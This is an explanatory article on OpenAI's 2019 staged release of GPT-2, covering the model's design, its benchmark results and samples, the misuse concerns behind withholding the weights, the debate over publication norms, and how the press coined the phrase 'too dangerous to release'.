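# OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and the claim that it was "too dangerous to release"

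## What GPT-2 was and what OpenAI released and withheld

GPT-2 is a computer program that writes text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, citing the risk of misuse. Two intermediate versions followed in May and August, and the largest came out on 5 November 2019. The phrase "too dangerous to release", by which people usually remember the episode, does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. It circulated in the press, according to The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay in favour of publishing the model.

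### How a language model writes

GPT-2 is a language model, meaning a program that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Given the opening "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too", a good language model assigns a high probability to "large" and a very low one to "Tuesday". Multiplying such probabilities, word after word, gives the probability of a whole text x:

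p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the successive words, or often fragments of words, and the vertical bar means "given". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of these units and can take up to 1,024 into account at a time, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that accompanied the announcement.

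A program that predicts the next word can also write, by picking a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text. The rule for picking is called the sampling method. For its public samples, OpenAI used top-k sampling, in which the program discards all but the k most likely words (k was 40 for the best-known sample) and picks one of those k at random. Because the choice is random, the same opening leads to a different continuation each time, and a user who dislikes one result can try again.

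A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the model's predictions of real text. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and the largest version of GPT-2, the full model, has about 1.5 billion. The file that contains the learned values is called the weights, and most of the dispute over GPT-2 concerned this file. Anyone who has it can run the model on their own machines without the developer's permission or knowledge.

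They can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of texts so that it imitates them. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon product reviews and could then generate new reviews for a given star rating and product category. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training from scratch. When Google published its language model BERT, *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) estimated that anyone could turn it into a leading question-answering system within a few hours on a single graphics processor.

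### Training on pages that Reddit users had linked

Little in GPT-2's design was new. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI blog post that announced the model, described it as a direct scale-up of GPT, OpenAI's June 2018 model, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. By file size, the data ratio looks closer to eight, since OpenAI had put GPT's training text at about 5GB, from a few thousand books, and GPT-2's came to 40GB. Both models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

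The bigger change was in the training text. Earlier language models had mostly been trained on one kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. Radford and colleagues wanted variety, but found that raw collections of web pages contained a lot of unintelligible text. Paying people to sort the pages would have been very expensive, so they collected pages linked to by users of the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three "karma", the points Reddit users receive when others approve of their posts. This produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates, some poor-quality pages and all of Wikipedia, which many tests of language models draw on, they had a collection of slightly over 8 million documents, which they named WebText.

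Radford and colleagues had reason to expect GPT-2 to learn more than fluent prose, because web pages contain incidental demonstrations of many tasks. For example, an article may quote a politician in French and then translate the remark, and a model that predicts such articles well has to pick up a little translation. They therefore tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", meaning without training it specifically for the task. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") to the end of a news article and let the model continue.

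### The scores and the samples

GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight standard datasets for language modelling, the task of predicting text. One of them was LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage that a person would need at least 50 words or word fragments of context to predict. GPT-2 scored 63.24%, against a previous record of 59.23% and a human score above 95%.

That comparison is less direct than the blog post's table of results suggests. Radford and colleagues first obtained 52.66%, below the old record. Most of the wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it, so the researchers added a filter against very common words, which raised the score to 63.24%. The previous record-holder had worked under a different restriction, choosing only among words that appeared in the passage. Memorised test passages explain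 almost none of the result, since accuracy fell only to 62.9% when the researchers excluded every example that overlapped with WebText.

LAMBADA also has a second measure, perplexity, which captures how uncertain the model is about the right answer:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )

GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on the LAMBADA benchmark from about 99 to 8.6. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI estimated human performance at roughly 1 to 2.

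Results on other tests were similar. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, seven points above the previous record and more than twenty below the human score. It came closest to human performance in choosing missing nouns in children's books, where it scored 93.3% and people scored 96%.

GPT-2 was weak at tasks with more obvious practical uses. It correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look things up. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its English-to-French translations were slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from a bilingual word list, which is unsurprising because the researchers had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training data and left only about 10MB of French. Radford and colleagues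 concluded that the zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" for practical applications.

GPT-2's writing caught the attention of people outside the field. For the best-known sample, a person supplied two sentences reporting that a scientist had found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with nine paragraphs in the style of a news report. It invented an evolutionary biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, used his name consistently and gave him plausible quotations, but it also described the unicorns as having four horns.

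The unicorn story was the best of ten attempts. OpenAI printed the number of tries beside each sample in the post. A report of stolen nuclear material and a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings* each took one try, though the battle scene contradicts itself by placing the dwarf Gimli in the middle of the fighting and also saying he took no part in it. A school essay on the American Civil War took five tries. An acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling each took 25.

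OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and said it could do badly on technical or obscure ones. Typical failures the company listed included repetitive text, abrupt changes of subject and mistakes about how the world works, such as descriptions of fires burning under water.

The numbers of tries do not show how many openings OpenAI tested before it chose these. The company acknowledged this further selection in a footnote and said it believed the samples were "not too unrepresentative". KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) says it would have been good to see the number of openings, but notes that OpenAI also published hundreds of raw samples and that few papers state how many attempts a good example took.

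The technical paper also includes unselected text, showing side by side how the smallest and largest models continued the same passages. Continuing an article about Muslim Spain, the smallest model placed the Spanish Empire in the 9th century BC. The largest model correctly named Granada as the last Muslim state in Spain but wrongly dated the Battle of Poitiers to 1189.

### What OpenAI published on 14 February

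OpenAI published the technical paper, the weights of the smallest model, the code for sampling text from it, and the raw samples. It withheld the WebText dataset, the training code, and the weights of the three larger models.

The paper described the design of all four models and how the researchers assembled WebText. An outsider who wanted the full model could follow that description, but would have had to collect the pages, write the training program and pay for the computing.

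Radford and colleagues described the smallest model as equivalent in size to the original GPT, which OpenAI had already released in 2018, and the next size up as equivalent to the largest BERT. The full model, which OpenAI withheld, was more capable than the smallest, which it published. On LAMBADA, the smallest model scored 46.0%, the two intermediate models 55.5% and 60.1%, and the full model 63.2%.

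### Why this was unusual

Researchers normally gave their trained models away, largely because training was expensive and nobody gained from repeating it. Training GPT had taken a month on eight graphics processors, and OpenAI released the model "so others can avoid it". Google did the same with BERT in November 2018, publishing the code and several trained models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, wrote that BERT had since led to a wave of further research, and that OpenAI "broke this trend of defaulting to openness". The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, also called the decision unusual for a community that was "extremely open" about sharing trained models.

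It was even more surprising from a company with "open" in its name. When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

OpenAI had qualified these promises before GPT-2. In an early mission statement, it promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but said that in the long term it expected to set up formal processes for withholding some of it. It went further in its 2018 Charter, saying that it published most of its research at the time but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI quoted this passage in the February post and said GPT-2 might be an early example.

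### From February to November

In its February post, OpenAI gave no schedule for further releases but promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update to the post, meaning that it would publish successively larger versions of the model, with time between them to study the effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes what was released at each stage. The final release came on a Tuesday, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019).

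| Date (2019) | Parameters, corrected | Parameters, as first stated | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, sampling code, raw samples |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of WebText, a first analysis of how to detect the outputs |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report, a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
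| 5 November | 1,558 million | 1,542 million | Code, a detector (a program that classifies text as machine-written or human), a model card describing limits and biases, an updated report |

The two columns of sizes describe the same four models. OpenAI miscounted the parameters in its original paper and first posts, and later added a note to the code's download page saying that the early figures "were wrong due to an error". The May update uses the old numbers and the August post uses the new ones, so the 345-million-parameter and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 mentioned in different sources are the same release. The correction made little practical difference for the full model, since OpenAI kept calling it the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

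In May OpenAI began sharing the two largest models with selected outside partners, before releasing them to the public. By August it had formal partnerships with Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Partners received the model itself under a non-commercial agreement, access to a secure interface for sampling from it, or both.

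Under the terms, as Solaiman and colleagues summarised them, a partner could not pass the model on, had to report on its research every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

OpenAI released the last of the withheld weights in November, but it never published all of WebText. Microsoft's *gpt2-large*, the page for the 774-million-parameter model in the company's online model catalogue, instead points readers to a list of the 1,000 web domains that appear most often in WebText.

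## OpenAI's case for holding the model back

OpenAI explained its decision in a few paragraphs of the February post, and its staff added to them in interviews over the following two weeks. They argued that a model like GPT-2 makes deceptive writing much cheaper to produce. They also argued that delay would do little harm, because a developer who waits can still publish later, while nobody can take the weights back after publishing them. Finally, they said that researchers should practise being careful on a mild case because they will probably build more dangerous systems in future.

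### Cheap text and a file that nobody can recall

OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money). People were already doing all of this. Political groups, for example, were using fake accounts and dedicated teams to harass individuals. OpenAI worried that a program that writes would make such work cheaper, just as image and video generators were already making fake pictures cheaper to produce.

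A year earlier, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had explained why lower costs might matter. Attackers usually have to choose between scale and effectiveness. Sending one generic phishing email to a million addresses costs almost nothing, but few people fall for it. A message tailored to one person works better, but somebody has to research and write it. If software can do that work, more people can mount tailored attacks, more often and against more targets.

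Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, applied similar reasoning to politics in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), an essay defending the decision. His main concern was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. Fake public comments in favour of ending US net neutrality rules were easy to spot because nearly all of them followed the same template. Hiring people to write varied comments takes time and money, but Zelikman argued that a campaigner could use GPT-2 to produce them without that expense. The model's tendency to contradict itself would matter little in a comment of two or three sentences.

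On the day of the announcement, Miles Brundage, a member of OpenAI's policy team and the lead author of the 2018 report, discussed GPT-2 in 80,000 Hours' podcast episode on *whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. He said the model's effect on society depended on both the quality of its text and its ability to write faster and in greater volume than any person.

Brundage also noted that a trained model is easy to copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the risks of general-purpose AI, explains that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw every copy or make sure that every copy receives safety updates. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, since a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release.

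How much a delay achieves depends on what people do with it. If nobody studies the model, builds a detector or changes a policy in the meantime, the delay only postpones the harm, and it may not do even that if another group publishes an equivalent model. OpenAI hoped that withholding the weights would at first limit how many organisations could publish such a model, and would give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications. It also suggested that governments should monitor the spread and capabilities of such systems, and that politicians might consider penalties for misusing them.

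Delay also had drawbacks. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI who thought the company had acted responsibly, said it made him sad to think of the "tinkerers" who could have built applications on the full model. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, described a larger risk that if researchers share less, a few wealthy laboratories and countries may gain disproportionate control over AI. A general habit of withholding models might have that effect, though withholding one for a few months would contribute little to it.

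### A claim about GPT-2 and a claim about norms

OpenAI's case combines two claims that need different evidence.

The claim is that publishing the full GPT-2 model would let people cause harm they could not already cause without it. Researchers now call this added harm marginal risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that it is the right way to judge the release of model weights. To show marginal risk for GPT-2, OpenAI would have had to estimate how much cheaper a propaganda campaign would be with the full model than with the small one it had just published, or with hired writers. It would also have had to show whether readers would believe the results and whether anyone planned to run such a campaign.

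OpenAI published very little evidence of this kind in February. It had the samples and the Amazon review generator, but it did not estimate costs or report any experiment with readers. In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been concerned in February about cheaper disinformation but unsure how best to characterise the risk.

The claim about norms is that AI researchers should get used to considering misuse before they publish. This could be true even if GPT-2 were harmless. It depends on whether much more dangerous models are coming soon and whether a habit formed on GPT-2 would carry over to them. Whittlestone and Ovadya say that if systems with much greater potential for harm are likely soon, it may be worth developing publication norms now, whether or not current systems need them, but that the effort is worth less if such systems are a long way off.

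OpenAI's staff said they wanted to influence norms. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brundage acknowledged that researchers had often kept models and code to themselves, but said OpenAI differed in giving misuse as its reason and announcing the decision in a way meant to start a debate. He described this as an attempt to establish "an explicit norm at AI Labs".

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, compared the announcement to launching a lawnmower by telling the press that it sometimes leaks oil, which few manufacturers would do. Clark thought journalists felt the risks of AI received too little coverage. He hypothesized that a developer who raised those risks first might get a better public discussion.

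Amanda Askell, a researcher on the same team, emphasised honesty. If OpenAI said what it was withholding and why, people who disagreed could at least follow its reasoning.

### Roots in 2016 and 2018

The idea of publishing less predated GPT-2. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the company's only fixed goal was its mission and that everything else was a tactic. He thought openness was the best tactic at the time, but he could imagine rare exceptions.

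OpenAI had earlier allowed for exceptions to publishing its research, but in its 2018 Charter it said it expected to publish less. It also expected sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" to become more important. OpenAI was concerned that the development of artificial general intelligence could become a race that left no time for adequate precautions. It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter contains no test for deciding which research to withhold.

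*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came closer to a practical proposal. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors from universities, companies and civil-society groups. They considered only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. One danger they discussed was that people might use machine-generated text to impersonate others or sway public opinion.

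Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI researchers let concerns about misuse influence what they work on. They proposed studying several alternatives to full openness, including risk assessments before publication in areas of special concern and arrangements for sharing research selectively. They left open whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication. They expected it would be difficult to limit the spread of an AI technique, because others can often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks.

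Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the GPT-2 post with four others, had worked on the 2018 report. Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, who also co-wrote the report, commented on drafts of the post. This overlap makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented its concern about misuse to promote GPT-2. Several of the people involved had also been calling for new ways of publishing before they had a model to try them on.

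### How certain OpenAI was

The February post was much more tentative than the phrase "too dangerous to release". OpenAI called both the decision and its discussion of it an experiment, and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the work, and left the strategy open to review in six months.

OpenAI did not propose to stop or slow the research itself. It argued that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to AI that nobody could control work on them without slowing the whole field.

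Given these qualifications, the fact that others could build the model does not refute OpenAI's case, since OpenAI had conceded this and claimed only to be limiting who could do so at first. An objector has to show that the time gained was too short to be useful, or that the drawbacks of withholding the model outweighed the benefits. But the qualifications also leave OpenAI claiming only that people could misuse GPT-2 and that the company did not know how much harm would result.

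Later in February, Askell and Brundage defended the decision to hold the model back in a live-streamed panel discussion with several of OpenAI's critics, TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). According to VentureBeat, they said OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad.

This argument reverses the usual burden of proof. Researchers normally publish unless someone gives them a reason not to, whereas Askell and Brundage wanted some assurance before publishing. This is reasonable when a release is irreversible and the possible harm is serious, but it is very demanding as a general rule. People can rarely be very confident that a general-purpose tool will be used more for good than for harm, and it is difficult to gain that confidence about a model that few people have used.

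### From withholding to staged release

In the May update to the post, OpenAI replaced this open-ended caution with a procedure, staged release. In the meantime its selected partners would study misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text. OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed before releasing the second-smallest model:

- how easily different kinds of users could produce coherent text with each size of model
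- how much human work went into producing the text
- how likely other groups were to replicate and publish the models, and when
- evidence of actual use, and experts' inferences about uses that OpenAI could not observe
- proofs of concept, such as the generator of Amazon reviews
- how much demand there was for the models for beneficial purposes
- the views of experts and of people with a stake in the decision.

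OpenAI judged that the second-smallest model carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest but a substantially lower one than the full model. It also believed that many groups could already train a similar model, and treated this as a reason to release it. This is an argument about marginal risk, since a developer prevents less misuse by withholding a model when others can easily build their own.

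The list was a clear improvement on February, when OpenAI had published no criteria. But it included no weights or thresholds, and OpenAI said it remained uncertain about some of the factors. An outsider could not have used the list to predict even roughly when the next model would come out.

In February, doubt about the balance of good and bad uses had been enough for OpenAI to keep the full model private. By August, OpenAI planned to release it within a few months, though it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan.

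OpenAI's documents from before November do not show that it planned these stages from the beginning. In February, OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the trained model, and did not mention releasing the intermediate sizes later. Even in the August post, it used the term "staged release" for the model published in May but not for the one published in February. In November, Solaiman and colleagues applied the term to the whole process, writing that instead of releasing the full model in February "we adopted a 'staged release' process".

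Zelikman's essay is useful evidence because he supported the decision and had every reason to describe it favourably. He understood it as a refusal to publish, and he preferred that to a fixed delay of some months because he did not think the delay would give lawmakers and researchers enough time to respond.

According to VentureBeat, Askell and Brundage said at the February panel that OpenAI had considered giving vetted researchers or industry partners access to the model, which became part of the later arrangement. OpenAI's promise to return to the subject after six months also left room for further releases. OpenAI probably decided to withhold the model in February without settling what would come next, and worked out the stages between then and May. It may have had a private plan, but it did not publish one. February's critics were therefore objecting to an indefinite refusal, and it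 is unfair to judge their arguments as if OpenAI had already offered them a schedule.

### Zelikman's defence of the decision

Zelikman thought GPT-2 could make the internet a much worse place, though he did not think it would "break the internet". In his essay, he mostly responds to people who said society would adapt to machine-written text as it had to edited photographs. He thought the comparison was poor because people use pictures mainly to support what they say in words, so readers lose something more basic if they can no longer assume that a person wrote the words.

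He then considered how websites and their users might adapt. Sites could verify every user's identity, but this would end anonymity, and only about 0.1% of Twitter users had verified accounts at the time. People could listen only to those they already trusted, but then they would hear fewer outside views and open forums would stop working. They could write posts too long and complicated for a model to imitate, but few people want to put that much work into every comment, and a better model would soon be able to imitate those posts too.

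Zelikman conceded two points that weaken the case for withholding GPT-2 in particular. He expected someone to put an equivalent model online within a few months. He also recognised that governments and large corporations, which stood to gain most from automated persuasion, could afford to build their own. Withholding the weights would therefore be least effective against these organisations.

He concluded from this that the field could not regulate itself and needed laws, and that OpenAI's refusal would give lawmakers some time and a reason to act. He called GPT-2 a "good toy example, with real implications", and thought researchers should argue about publication while the stakes were fairly low so that they would have expectations and guidelines ready for harder cases. Most of his essay describes the dangers of machine-written text, but its conclusion depends on the claim about norms.

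### Building a norm on an unproven danger

That leaves the least secure part of OpenAI's case. Can a field learn caution from a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous?

There are good reasons to think developers can learn from practising on a less dangerous model. If they wait for one that is clearly dangerous, they will have to invent their procedures under pressure, when a mistake could do serious harm. The GPT-2 decision did inspire some practice. In early March, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, held a dinner with OpenAI. *When is it appropriate to publish high-stakes AI research*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company and debated whether to publish its research.

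*GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, an essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits OpenAI's decision with starting the most attention-grabbing discussion of AI governance in 2019. That is weaker evidence of a norm than of a discussion, because a norm requires people to agree on what to do. The guests at the March dinner did not agree on whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing.

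Practising the procedure also does not teach anyone when to use it. In the February post OpenAI cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated responsible publication, and Jeremy Howard drew a similar comparison with the disclosure of software flaws. But those fields have institutions for assessing danger. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk, and established bodies manage the disclosure of information that attackers could exploit. Nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable role in February 2019. The company acted on its own assessment of the model and published little of that assessment.

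Researchers might conclude from that example that a laboratory may withhold its work whenever it is worried. Such a rule would be easy to abuse, because a laboratory could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep valuable research private. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that an established process for deciding what to withhold could prevent such abuse and give the decisions legitimacy. They also recommended studying possible misuse with specialists from outside AI, such as experts on misinformation. OpenAI's partnerships were a step in this direction, but it introduced them three months after first deciding to hold the model back, too late to inform that decision. In November, Solaiman and colleagues still saw an "urgent need" for principled ways of weighing harms against benefits before publication.

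OpenAI's two claims are also in tension. GPT-2 was suitable for practice only if its risks were mild, yet OpenAI introduced the decision by citing concerns about malicious applications. If OpenAI had wanted only to practise, it could have said that GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous and that it was testing a procedure for later models. It came close to this when it called the decision an experiment, but it never said that the risk was small, and in February it did not know whether it was.

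The claim about norms could be right even if OpenAI misjudged GPT-2, because it concerns models that did not yet exist. That also makes it hard to test. Clark acknowledged this difficulty in a later essay about the decision, quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He said that a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

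## The charge that the danger was hype

Many AI researchers did not believe OpenAI was being cautious. They accused it of exaggerating an ordinary piece of research to get attention, and they could point to days of news coverage about a program "too dangerous to release". OpenAI had not used those words in its announcement, but it had briefed selected journalists beforehand and emphasised the risk of misuse, so it bears some responsibility for what they wrote.

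### How the phrase arose

In the February post, OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It had told the press much the same in advance. According to *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big, bad text generator?*, a Next Web article critical of both OpenAI and the reporters, the company emailed the news to selected journalists, who agreed not to publish it before a set time. The Next Web considered this normal practice. The sentence it quotes from the email, about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", also appears in the public post.

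Some journalists could also try the model. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), published on the day of the announcement, disclosed that OpenAI had let the magazine test the text generator. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote that a small number of journalists had access to the full model. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, described limited access to a demo version. These accounts are compatible if the journalists typed prompts into a program that ran the full model on OpenAI's machines. None suggests that OpenAI gave the press the weights.

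Researchers outside the company complained that they had no such access. Language-processing researcher Matt Gardner wrote on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, although journalists had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". OpenAI had shown drafts of the post to several outsiders, including the language researcher Sam Bowman, but reading a draft did not allow them to test the model.

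The headlines appeared as soon as the embargo ended. The Guardian's news report carried the words "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, collected two more in a blog post that week, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (Lipton, 2019). Wired's was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and a Guardian columnist told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. On 15 February The Independent made the claim without the "may be" in Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*.

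Cockburn's article opens by claiming that OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous to make public. He then quotes the company several times, always from the blog post, but none of the quotations contains that judgement. He leaves out OpenAI's statement that its release decision was an experiment and might be wrong.

In interviews, OpenAI's staff were mostly milder than the headlines. Jack Clark, the policy director, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had quickly found in testing that the model could produce "malicious-esque content quite easily". But he thought the serious danger would come if the technology matured, perhaps in one or two years, when people could use it for disinformation or propaganda. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*, a digest of other outlets' reports, quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm", though that might change after two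 or three more years of progress.

The Week also repeats a stronger remark by David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, who told Wired that someone with malicious intent could use the system to "generate high-quality fake news". Luan did not say when this would be possible, and a reporter could reasonably have taken him to mean the model OpenAI had just built.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives later said they had not meant journalists to think the company knew GPT-2 was dangerous. They said the company was unsure whether the model was safe and worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

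The Guardian's wording, that GPT-2 "may be" too dangerous to release, is a reasonable paraphrase, because a company that refuses to publish something people might misuse is treating it, at least for the moment, as too dangerous to publish. Without "may be", readers would think that OpenAI had assessed GPT-2 and found it dangerous, when it had told the public that it did not know.

A few people noticed at the time that the press's wording differed from OpenAI's. Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, a short item on a site for software developers, attributed the words "Too Dangerous to Make Public" to "Wired's interpretation of OpenAI's statements". Others attributed such words to OpenAI itself. According to Lipton, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar within days accused the company of using "too dangerous to release" claims as clickbait. An essay from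 Arrowsmith Press quotes OpenAI as telling the technology press that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to make public", which is the wording of Wired's headline.

In August, MIT Technology Review (2019) described GPT-2 as so good at generating fake news that OpenAI had decided not to release it. Even The Next Web, which had called the February headlines misleading, used "too dangerous to release" in a headline when the full model came out in November. Anthropic issued a warning about its model Claude Mythos in 2026, and in June of that year the phrase resurfaced, attributed to Dario Amodei personally. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's original post, but it contains no such statement.

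### "Interesting but not surprising"

Lipton thought the press had sensationalized routine science. Researchers had spent the previous year training large language models and reusing them for other tasks. The AllenNLP group had published one called ELMo, and Google had followed with BERT. In December 2018 another Google team had applied the same approach to piano music. Lipton, who has a background in music and is not easily excited by computer-written pieces, was surprised by how well the pieces held together over time.

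He saw GPT-2 as the next step along this path. He called the results "interesting but not surprising" and expected that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have produced them within a month or two. The Next Web thought the story's headline should have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator."

Critics said GPT-2 contained no new algorithm, and nobody seriously disputed this, since OpenAI itself had called the model a direct scale-up of its predecessor. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, agreed but still considered the result important in an analysis that KDnuggets republished. In late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue systems for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He did not think a colleague shown GPT-2's unicorn story the day before OpenAI's announcement would have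 believed that a machine had written it.

Jeremy Howard replied more directly that a technology's effect on society does not depend on whether it is technically novel. A familiar method can become much more useful, to good and bad users alike, when applied on a larger scale. Lack of novelty is a good reason to doubt that GPT-2 was a scientific breakthrough, but it has little bearing on whether people could misuse it.

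Lipton had taken the risks of machine-written text seriously since 2015, when he trained neural networks to write product reviews and found that they could imitate a particular reviewer's style. But he was puzzled that OpenAI acted as if its technology were different from everyone else's. If other laboratories were about to build the same thing, he could not see what any one of them would achieve by keeping its version private.

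A reader objected in the comments that OpenAI had already answered this. The company had acknowledged that others could reproduce the model, and had said it wanted to start a discussion and gain some time. Lipton replied that trying to address a question is not the same as answering it convincingly. He still thought that withholding this model achieved nothing, and that a "PR stunt" was the wrong way to begin a serious conversation. His first objection, about the value of delay, depends on how quickly other groups built and published an equivalent model.

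Another reader, who directed a centre for health communication at Northwestern University, disagreed with Lipton about whether GPT-2 was news. He had published on machine learning in the 1980s but could now barely keep up with the field. He had not known that programs could write long, coherent passages, and he suggested that specialists had lost sight of how remarkable this was. Lipton agreed that the public should know what current systems can do, but did not think a "splashy press release" mixed with a policy agenda was the way to tell them.

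The reader's point considerably weakens the charge of hype. Progress that looks gradual to specialists can reach everyone else all at once, and a newspaper that reports it is not necessarily exaggerating. Newspapers exaggerated when they told their readers to expect an apocalypse.

### Choosing the best samples

Sceptics also objected that OpenAI had impressed people with hand-picked samples. Anyone can make a program look good by running it many times and printing the best result. The EFF wrote that it was hard to say how advanced or frightening the full model was because outsiders could not run it.

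OpenAI had been fairly open about this, and critics could cite the raw samples it had published as evidence against it. Gulf News' *Artificial intelligence is getting good at fake news* found that the text GPT-2 wrote without a prompt ranged from "slightly surreal to downright bizarre". The examples include a chronology of a tax scandal involving the late Senator John McCain and a review of a bass guitar with a "fun, smoky tone".

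The raw files were easy to misread. Hugh Zhang, who wrote The Gradient's open letter asking OpenAI to publish the model, had to correct the letter after linking to the wrong samples. The mistake matters because a model's output depends on how it is generated. For instance, a propagandist would give the model an opening on a chosen subject, but without an opening the text could be about anything.

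Gulf News made a different mistake about the unicorn story. It explained the ten attempts by saying that GPT-2 becomes more confident and coherent the more it "exercises" on a subject. The model learns nothing between attempts, and each one starts from the same weights.

The number of tries says something about misuse as well as about honesty. If a proportion p of the model's attempts is good enough to use, a person needs on average

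1/p attempts

to get one usable text. On subjects where GPT-2 wrote reasonably about half the time, that means two attempts. If the rant against recycling, which took 25 tries, is typical of its subject, it means about 25, and somebody has to read them all. A propagandist can select just as OpenAI did, so the best samples do show what a person and the model can produce together. But the reading costs time, which eats into the saving that worried OpenAI in the first place. Nobody measured this cost in February.

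Some readers suspected that GPT-2 was stitching together passages it had memorised. Lowe pointed to a check in the technical paper. The researchers had measured how many word sequences the model's samples shared with its training text, and found less overlap than for human-written pages kept out of training. This is good evidence that the model was not mainly copying, although it could still have reproduced occasional passages.

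MIT Technology Review's own test gives some independent support for OpenAI's description and roughly agrees with its estimate. The magazine found that GPT-2 produced superficially coherent gibberish "a lot of the time", or text that seemed to come from online news, but was also often remarkably good at realistic writing.

More people could judge for themselves in August, when OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model. The writer at The Next Web who had mocked the February coverage tried it, called it the scariest thing they had ever seen, and said readers would be surprised how few clicks it took to get convincing text.

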